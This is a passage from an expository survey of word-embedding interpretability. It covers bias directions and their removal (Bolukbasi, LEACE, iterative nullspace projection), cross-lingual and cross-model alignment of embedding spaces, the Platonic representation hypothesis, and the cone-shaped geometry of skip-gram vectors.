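Results can also change from one run to the next. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and reported that the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. They do not explain how they matched dimensions between the runs, which matters a great deal because the numbering of dimensions is arbitrary. They also point out that when several dictionary items are very similar, a penalty on absolute values tends to select one of them more or less at random. By contrast, when Arora and colleagues reran their method from different random starts, a large fraction of the atoms had a close match in the other run. Rotations can be fairly stable as well. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compared two fastText models of Russian after rotating each by singular value decomposition, and the leading rotated axes shared many more of their extreme words than the original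 axes did.

The names given to dimensions are the least secure part of the interpretation. Someone who names a dimension after reading its top words may be describing only those words. The intrusion test has the same weakness because it uses four or five words, while a SPINE unit is active for about 15% of the vocabulary, or more than 2,000 words. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter check for sentence vectors, which samples from all the sentences for which a dimension is active and measures how similar they are.

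Choosing the names in advance does not solve the problem either. In Templeton's classifier, the dimension named *shall* was one of the stronger signs of a positive film review, which seems absurd from the name alone. Its highest-scoring words were *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, so it apparently recorded a formal, old-fashioned tone.

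## Can a concept such as gender be found as a direction and removed?

Methods that look for readable dimensions may not find one that matches the property a researcher cares about. A researcher can instead choose the property first and find its direction from words that differ mainly in that property, such as *he* and *she*. The result, called a concept direction, is a line in the embedding space along which that property varies. Researchers have used concept directions with moderate success to measure associations with gender, class or size in a body of text. Removing those associations has proved much harder.

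### From word pairs to a direction

A single offset such as *woman* minus *man* is only a rough guide to gender, because *man* is also an exclamation and a verb. Researchers therefore combine several pairs. Suppose that in an invented three-dimensional space, *she* minus *he* is (1.2, 0.2, 0) and *woman* minus *man* is (0.8, −0.2, 0). Their average is the direction *g* = (1, 0, 0), because the parts specific to each pair cancel.

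Principal component analysis can do the same job by finding the single direction that accounts for as much of the differences as possible. On these two pairs, it gives a direction about 2 degrees away from the average. The analysis has to measure each word from the midpoint of its own pair. Standard principal component analysis would instead subtract the average difference from every difference, which would remove the direction it is meant to find.

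A word's score is its projection onto *g*, the dot product $w\cdot g$. Suppose *nurse* is (0.6, 0.8, 0), *receptionist* is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and *captain* is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), all of length 1. Their scores are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6, so *nurse* and *receptionist* are on the female side and *captain* is on the male side.

To remove the direction, the program subtracts the projection and scales the result back to length 1:

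$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{|w-(w\cdot g)\,g|}$$

For *nurse*, this gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. *Receptionist* becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6) and *captain* becomes (0, 0, 1). All three words now score zero.

### Occupations between *she* and *he*

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took word2vec vectors trained on Google News and projected those for occupations onto the vector for *she* minus the vector for *he*. The occupations furthest toward *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those furthest toward *he* were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. They also asked people in the United States which occupations were stereotypically male or female, and the answers had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. The projections had a correlation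 of 0.81 with those from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the stereotypes were not specific to one algorithm or one set of texts.

To find a gender direction they could remove, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ten word pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. One direction accounted for most of the variation. They wanted to keep gender in words such as *queen*, so they compiled 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more. It labelled 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases as gender-specific. They removed the gender component from all the others. They also made the two words in pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* equally distant from every neutral word, so that *babysit* was no longer closer to *grandmother*.

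They then had a program generate 150 analogies for *she* and *he*, before and after the edit. Most judges agreed that an analogy was stereotyped for 19% of the original set and 6% of the new one. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy barely changed. Generated analogies are a poor measure of bias, as the *doctor* example showed, but the same procedure produced both sets, so they can still be compared.

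Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that gender could affect the similarity between two gender-neutral words, which they called indirect bias. *Receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and removing the gender direction cut its cosine similarity with *softball* by 67%. They reported encouraging examples in which indirect bias decreased, but they had no independent standard for how similar such words should be.

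### An association test for word vectors

Psychologists measure unspoken associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair one category with another. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to word vectors. Their test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. The association of one word *w* is

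$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

and the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

The largest possible effect size is 2. The *p*-value is the fraction of all possible splits of the target words into two equal groups that give a larger difference than the one observed.

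An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives the results in detail. One test compared eight male names, such as *John*, and eight female names, such as *Amy*, with career words such as *salary* and family words such as *wedding*. In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the male names were closer to the career words, with an effect size of 1.81. The psychological test, taken by 38,797 people, had an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because the first depends on variation among words and the second on variation among people.

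The draft also compares the vectors with employment data. Across 50 occupations, the association of the occupation's word with female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. So some of what the test detects is accurate information about society, whether or not anyone wants a program to act on it.

If all vectors have length 1, the association *s* is itself a projection, equal to the dot product of *w* with the average attribute vector in *A* minus the average in *B*. The name test therefore scores each name along a career–family direction. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of names separate, not how far apart they are, so shrinking every association to a tenth of its value would leave the effect size unchanged. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 paper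 in which Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the test systematically overestimates gender bias.

### Directions as measuring instruments

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested concept directions on less contentious properties. To build a scale for size, they subtracted the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and averaged the nine differences. They projected the GloVe vectors for animals onto this line and compared the order with human ratings. They ran 52 such tests, each pairing one of nine categories with one of 17 properties, and had 25 people rate the items in each.

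The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47. The best result was 0.94, for first names on a scale from male to female. The worst was −0.15, for cities by cost, and the method also failed to sort professions into indoor and outdoor ones (−0.12). The ratings were generally very consistent, so disagreement among the raters does not explain most of the failures. The method may fail because text seldom mentions a property that readers already know, or because the chosen opposites also differ in some other way.

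When Grand and colleagues projected words onto only one end of the scale, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation across all the tests fell to 0.06. *Large* and *small* occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors share a lot that has nothing to do with size, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

Sociologists have used the same method to study culture. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) averaged word pairs such as *rich* and *poor* into a class direction, and did the same for gender and race. They reported that words' scores along these directions correlated with the answers to a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, for example by placing *steak* on a scale from feminine to masculine. The angle between two directions also indicates how related the properties are, since unrelated properties should be roughly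 at right angles. By training vectors on books from different periods, they could study attitudes that no survey had recorded. According to *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021), their results suggest that education was linked to class through ideas of cultivation earlier in the twentieth century, and became associated with class in its own right only in recent decades.

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the vectors contain bias because they accurately reflect a biased culture. Removing the bias would therefore destroy the data needed to study that culture. The researchers also note that race has more than two categories, so their line from *black* to *white* captures only part of it.

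### What is left after removal

In the invented example, removing *g* gave *nurse*, *receptionist* and *captain* the same gender score. But the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* fell only from 0.87 to 0.80, while the cosine between *nurse* and *captain* was 0 afterward, so anyone who knows that *receptionist* was on the female side can still guess that *nurse* was too.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real vectors. They tested the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered and a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues had trained to confine gender to one coordinate, which users could discard. They took the 5,000 words that had been most strongly male or female before the change, leaving out words gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 of these words and had it guess the original gender association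 of the other 4,000. The classifier could draw curved boundaries between the groups.

In a separate test, a clustering program divided the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without using any labels. A third test counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours had been on the male side and correlated that number with the profession's original score.

| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after removal | GloVe, ordinary training | GloVe, gender confined |
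|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Agreement of clusters with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The gender direction therefore indicated a word's associations well, but the vectors also encoded them elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to methods that correct each word separately and ignore its neighbours. Their method also pushes a word away from neighbours whose similarity to it depends heavily on gender.

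Some of the remaining information that the classifier uses may reflect topic rather than prejudice. The strongly female words in the clustering test included *sew* and *diets*, and the male ones included *teammates* and *knee surgery*. These words differ in topic, and a useful embedding has to preserve that difference. Gonen and Goldberg answer that discrimination can work through topics. A program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés without using *he* or *she*. Whether the vectors are still biased therefore depends partly on how they will be used.

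Removing more directions of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, applied principal component analysis to gender pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, then removed the leading components one after another. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pairs, and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing the first component reduced the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction almost to zero, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the projection measures what was removed.

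The association test is more informative because it uses other words. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, its score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, in a different pattern for each embedding. Words also lost more of their original neighbours. They found that no single number of removed components was best for every embedding and measure.

### Directions learned from labelled examples

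A linear classifier can also be used to find a direction. It multiplies the entries of a vector by learned weights, adds them up, and compares the total with a threshold, so the list of weights is itself a direction. In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied this to image-recognition networks. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random pictures, and called the resulting direction a concept activation vector. They could then test whether stripes mattered to the answer *zebra* by measuring how the network's score for *zebra* changed when its activations moved slightly in that direction. The method needs only examples of the concept and a comparison set, not pairs of opposites.

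In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to decide what to remove. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a GloVe vector belonged to a male or a female word, removed the direction it had used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process 35 times. A linear classifier could distinguish the two groups perfectly before the procedure, but its accuracy afterwards was 49.3%, no better than guessing.

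The learned directions worked better than ones chosen by hand. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds, but removing ten directions taken from pairs such as *she* and *he* left it at 80.7%. In the three association tests that Ravfogel and colleagues ran, including the one for careers and families, the link was no longer significant. Each set had only a few names, so some association may have remained.

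But a small neural network, which is not limited to straight boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing on the same vectors, so one such classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. Words' neighbours still reflected gender too, and the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that *chemist* may remain close to formerly male words because those words are also about science.

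They also tried the method on BERT's representations of 393,423 short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. One measure of unfairness is how much more often the classifier is correct for one gender than for the other. After 300 rounds, this gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 on average, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Removing gender may not require so many rounds. Suppose female words average (1, 0.5) and male words average (−1, −0.5), and the first classifier uses the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves averages of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so a second classifier can still separate the groups. Removing the direction between the two averages instead moves both to (0, 0) in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that this single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35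 rounds did, and changed words' neighbours less. The repeated method still gave better results on the association test, for reasons that remained unclear.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that linear predictors can learn nothing about a concept from a set of vectors if and only if every class has the same average vector. "Learn nothing" here means that no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. The result holds for every convex loss, including those normally used to train linear classifiers.

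One half of the proof shows that if all the classes have the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average vector. Because the classes share that average, the predictor gives the same output there for every class, so its overall loss is at least that of a constant guess.

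Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. It stretches the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the stretching. For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

$$x' = x-\frac{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

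where μ is the average of all the vectors, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. Each vector moves along δ by an amount that depends on that spread. If the spread is equal in all directions, this is ordinary projection, measured from the average vector. There is no repeated training, because the averages and the covariance matrix determine the answer.

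Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2 along some line, and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way will ignore these values. Yet a threshold at 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that when the class averages are equal, a linear score can still do better than chance on a common measure of how well it ranks members of one class above members of the other.

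LEACE also does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, which can use differences in the shape or spread of the classes. To address this, *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers in the repeated method with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide how to move each vector. This approach offers no comparable guarantee against a network with a different design.

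The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole, so it can fail within a subgroup. For example, female nurses might score 1 along some direction and male nurses −1, while female surgeons score −1 and male surgeons 1. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but among nurses alone the score still reveals everyone's gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies the same weakness in embeddings from foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks whose outputs serve many tasks. It distinguishes equal averages across all the data from equal averages within each group that matters to a task.

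Erasure can also remove useful information. If most nurses in the data are women, removing gender removes some of the evidence that a person is a nurse. A later method, SPLINCE, equalises the class averages while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label a task has to predict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the constraints of both LEACE and SPLINCE from a single framework.

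In a language model, erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because the next layer is nonlinear and could turn leftover traces back into a difference between averages. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. If predictions get worse after scrubbing, the model presumably used that information, though some of the loss could come from damage to other information. Smaller edits reduce this damage, and Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE preserved performance substantially better than other methods that also equalise the averages. They acknowledge that linear erasure limits a network only to the extent that it extracts concepts linearly, but they take earlier interpretability research as a sign that networks often do.

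## Can the spaces of two different models be matched?

A gender direction found in one set of word2vec vectors can't be reused in another set, even if both were trained on the same text. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change word2vec's loss, so the third coordinate in one run has no counterpart in the next. But if two spaces arrange their words in similar ways, a single transformation should map one onto the other. Researchers first tried this with pairs of languages.

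### From English to Spanish

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the vectors for *one* to *five* and *uno* to *cinco*. After they turned the plots by hand, the two arrangements looked alike. To test the idea properly, they took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

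$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wx_i-z_i\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of a word and $z_i$ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by *W* and returns the word in the other language with the highest cosine. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. English to Spanish worked best with 800 for English and 200 for Spanish.

The mapping's top Spanish translation was correct for 33% of the next 1,000 English words by frequency. Comparing spellings scored 13%, and comparing co-occurrence counts scored 19%. With several billion words of training text, the mapping reached 53%, and the correct word was among the top five 75% of the time. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% for the top five covers only the half of the test words with the highest confidence scores. However, all these scores count synonyms as mistakes.

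### Allowing only rotations

An unrestricted matrix can stretch the English space and so change which English words are close to each other. Xing and colleagues found in 2015 that translation improves if *W* has to be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Finding the best such matrix is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Schönemann published its exact solution in 1966:

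$$W^*=\arg\min_{W^TW=I}\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F=UV^T,\qquad\text{where } U\Sigma V^T=\mathrm{SVD}(YX^T).$$

The columns of *X* are the word vectors, and the columns of *Y* are the vectors of the words' translations. SVD is singular value decomposition. The subscript *F* means that the size of a matrix is measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Because *W* preserves lengths, bringing the mapped words close to their translations is the same as maximizing the sum of their dot products. That sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $W^TYX^T$, which equals the trace of $Z\Sigma$, where $Z=V^TW^TU$. *Z* is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the entries of Σ are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when *Z* is the identity matrix, which gives $W=UV^T$.

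In an invented example, let *cat* be (3, 4), *dog* (4, 3), *gato* (−4, 3) and *perro* (−3, 4). Then

$$YX^T=\begin{pmatrix}-24&-25\\25&24\end{pmatrix},\qquad UV^T=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a quarter turn counterclockwise. If *horse* is at (5, 2), the program looks for *caballo* near (−2, 5).

### Translation without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a mapping without using any known translations. They trained a network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped English vectors from real vectors of the other language, while adjusting the mapping, *W*, to make that harder. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlapped, they collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated them as a dictionary and applied the Procrustes formula.

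They also had to deal with hubs, words that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Their score lowers the rank of such words by subtracting two averages:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y).$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and $r_S(y)$ is the same average for the candidate translation. With a dictionary, this correction alone raised English-to-Spanish accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. The table gives the accuracy on 1,500 test words, with 200,000 candidates to choose from:

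| From English to | 5,000-word dictionary | Discriminator only | Discriminator, then Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 77.8% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 18.6% | 28.2% |

From English to Italian, accuracy with a dictionary was 44.9% for vectors trained on general web pages and 63.7% for vectors trained on Wikipedia. Most of the gain came from the text rather than the embedding method. Conneau and colleagues suggest that this is because Wikipedias in different languages have similar co-occurrence statistics.

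Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on harder cases. For comparison, they also ran Procrustes with a makeshift dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages:

| From English to | No dictionary | Identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
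| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A much larger Finnish corpus did not help. Even English-to-Spanish translation accuracy fell to nearly zero when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. The same happened when one set came from skip-gram and the other from CBOW, word2vec's other training method, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

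Søgaard and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in shape between the spaces. They drew graphs linking each word to its nearest neighbours, and the graph of English nouns exactly matched the graph of their Spanish translations in only one of ten samples. This test is very strict, since one changed neighbour breaks the match, and English to Spanish worked well anyway. Their graded measure of how similar two graphs are is more useful, as it had a correlation of 0.89 with translation accuracy, although across only eight language pairs.

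But shape can explain at most part of the failure. Starting from identical spellings produced a usable mapping for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, so one existed, but training with the discriminator usually failed to find it. It succeeded in about one run in ten, with accuracy similar to that for Turkish. Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 also raised accuracy for Greek to 24%, but lowered it for Spanish to 50%. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) later reported that the neighbour graphs of two languages become more alike in fewer dimensions.

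### One language at two dates

Procrustes can also align word vectors from two periods of the same language. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained vectors on each decade of large collections of books and rotated each decade's space onto the next. They measured a word's movement as 1 minus the cosine between its aligned vectors. The alignment removes any shift that all words share, so the method detects change only relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

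In English fiction, they judged that seven of the ten words whose vectors moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s had really changed. One was *gay*, and another was *wanting*, whose neighbours changed from *lacking* and *deficient* to *wanted* and *wishing*. *Romance* made the list only because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers. Count vectors need no alignment, since each column belongs to a known context word, but only one of the ten words that moved most in them had really changed.

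Hamilton and colleagues also proposed two laws: frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster than other words of the same frequency. Rare words have less reliable vectors, so sampling noise can make them seem to move when their meaning has not changed. For this reason, the researchers used word2vec instead of vectors from a compressed PMI table, and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors.

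Researchers still use the alignment method. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) described it as still the predominant approach in practice, and *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) used it with 210 anchor words to study Sinhala across several centuries.

### Comparing whole networks

A network's layer has no vocabulary to align, but researchers can run the same inputs through two networks. Each input then gives a pair of vectors, one from each network, so researchers don't need a dictionary. In *SVCCA* (short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) used such pairs to compare layers of different sizes.

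The method starts with two tables, *A* and *B*, which hold the two layers' vectors for the same inputs, one row per input. Singular value decomposition reduces each table to the directions that account for 99% of its variation, on the assumption that the rest is mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for a direction *w* in the first reduced table and a direction *v* in the second along which the inputs' scores correlate as strongly as possible. With scores measured from their averages, the correlation is

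$$\rho=\frac{\langle A'w,\;B'v\rangle}{\lVert A'w\rVert\,\lVert B'v\rVert}.$$

The search then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the similarity score is the average of all the correlations. Suppose the second layer is a copy of the first with one axis stretched tenfold. No rotation can match the two, but all the correlations are 1. A high score means the layers contain much the same information up to a linear transformation, even if they place the inputs at different distances from each other.

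In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a recurrent language model for 50 passes over its training text. After each pass, they used SVCCA to compare it with smaller networks trained to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or the Wikipedia article it came from. The practical maximum score was about 0.64, the peak similarity between two language models that differed only in their random starting values. At the low end, networks trained on shuffled labels still scored above zero.

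Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learned parts of speech earlier than topic. The model's recurrent layers were most similar to the part-of-speech network, while similarity to the topic network took longest to settle. But the topic score stayed below the score for shuffled topic labels, which makes the conclusion about topic less secure. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a vector, on the same model. The probes' results hardly changed during the model's training, although the model changed a great deal.

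*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a popular alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks without aligning their spaces. For each network, CKA makes a table of dot products between its representations of every two inputs. It then centres both tables, treats each as one long vector, and takes the cosine between them. Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that CKA reliably identified corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random starting weights, while several other measures did not.

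The resemblance between these measures and the mapping of word vectors is weak evidence of borrowing, because canonical correlation analysis (Hotelling, 1936) and Schönemann's solution are both decades older than word2vec. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) do trace similarity measures back to the study of word vectors in *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research. They also argue that early criticisms of word-vector geometry still apply to such measures, citing Davari and colleagues (2023).

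### Do all models converge on one geometry?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave images to one and the captions to the other. They then measured how much each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model's space overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's space. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better.

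The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or large differences that still need explaining.

Huh and colleagues suggest that different models are converging toward vectors whose dot products equal PMI plus a constant, and they showed that contrastive training on observations that occur together leads to such vectors. Levy and Goldberg had already proved nearly the same thing for skip-gram, but Huh and colleagues refer readers to a 2018 paper on contrastive learning for the derivation. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence, the PMI values are the same for images and sentences, and so are the ideal dot products. Real images and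 sentences do not match up this way, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Any two networks' tables of dot products then look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so CKA is high even for unrelated vectors. The other reason is depth. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

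Their remedy resembles the shuffling test for analogies. They shuffle the pairing between images and captions many times, recompute the final score each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 therefore becomes 0.25.

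Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a measure based on Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they agree on the distances. The researchers regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis, and they note that finding no evidence of global convergence with their test does not prove that there is none. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also says that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

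Agreement between models also would not show that they have converged on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds share structure. But it objects that the events in Huh and colleagues' account are not a representation, so representations cannot converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about.

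### Translating between text embedding models

The evidence for a common structure is stronger among models that all learn from text. Search systems often use text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one such model's space into another's without using any passage that both models had processed. They name the alignment of word embeddings across languages as an inspiration for their method, vec2vec.

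Vec2vec keeps the discriminator of Conneau and colleagues but replaces the single matrix with small neural networks that translate vectors through a shared space. It also requires that a vector translated to the other model's space and back return to its starting point, and that translation preserve the dot products between passages. In one test, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either requirement.

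Some of their model pairs were easy to match, because three of the models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their vectors were nearly interchangeable without translation. For models with different base networks, which are a harder test, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one between 82% and 100% of the time. The translations were still inexact, with average cosines to the correct vectors of 0.74 to 0.87. But they were good enough to be a security risk, since for some pairs of models the researchers recovered information from as many as 80% of a sample of private emails using only the emails' vectors.

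Accuracy varied much more on material unlike the training text. On medical records, it ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different base networks. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. These results fit the narrower form of the hypothesis that Jha and colleagues propose, which covers only models with the same kind of data and training objective. They also allow a less Platonic explanation, since models that learn from similar text would be expected to pick up the same co-occurrence statistics.

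Training was also unstable, as it had been for Finnish and Greek, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), returned to linear transformations and cited the 2013 paper on translating between English and Spanish.

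## When did readings of word vectors mislead?

Gröger and colleagues found that a similarity score for two networks can rise simply because the networks are wide. Researchers had similar problems with word vectors years earlier. Unrelated words had high cosines because of the shape of the vector space, and lists of neighbours changed from one training run to the next. Vectors that did well on similarity tests did badly in applications, and classifiers recovered a lot of grammatical information from untrained networks.

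### Vectors in a narrow cone

The natural reading of a cosine, with near zero meaning "unrelated" and high meaning "alike", is safe only if the vectors point in all directions, and skip-gram vectors do not. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors on a sample of Wikipedia and picked 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands. They took the dot product of each word's vector with the average vector. All the products were large and positive, whereas evenly spread vectors would have given a mixture of positive and negative values.

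Mimno and Thompson traced the cone to the noise words. At the start of training, all dot products are near zero, so σ gives every pair a probability of about 0.5. A noise word then moves the vectors as much as a real neighbour does, and there are typically five noise words for each real one. Early training therefore mostly pushes the word vectors and the context vectors into opposite regions. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of noise words from 1 to 15, the word vectors clustered more tightly around their average direction.

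GloVe uses no noise words, and its vectors formed no such cone. Their direction did vary with frequency, and the vectors for rare words pointed away from an average that gave each frequency band equal weight. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this study as evidence that frequency, more than meaning, shapes word vectors. Their claim fits the GloVe results better than the skip-gram results, where frequency made little difference except for rare words.

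The cone did little harm on standard tests. Subtracting the average vector from every skip-gram vector lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one similarity test and raised it from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. But the cone can mislead people who treat a cosine as an absolute measure of similarity, because any two vectors in it have a fairly high cosine.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a stronger correction in which they subtracted the average vector and then removed a few directions that dominated the space. The edited vectors did consistently better than the originals on similarity, analogy and sentence tasks in several languages. Removing too many directions would presumably make the vectors worse, because Karkada and colleagues found that a few of the strongest patterns make up most of the shared offset between forms such as *going* and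 *went*.

### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

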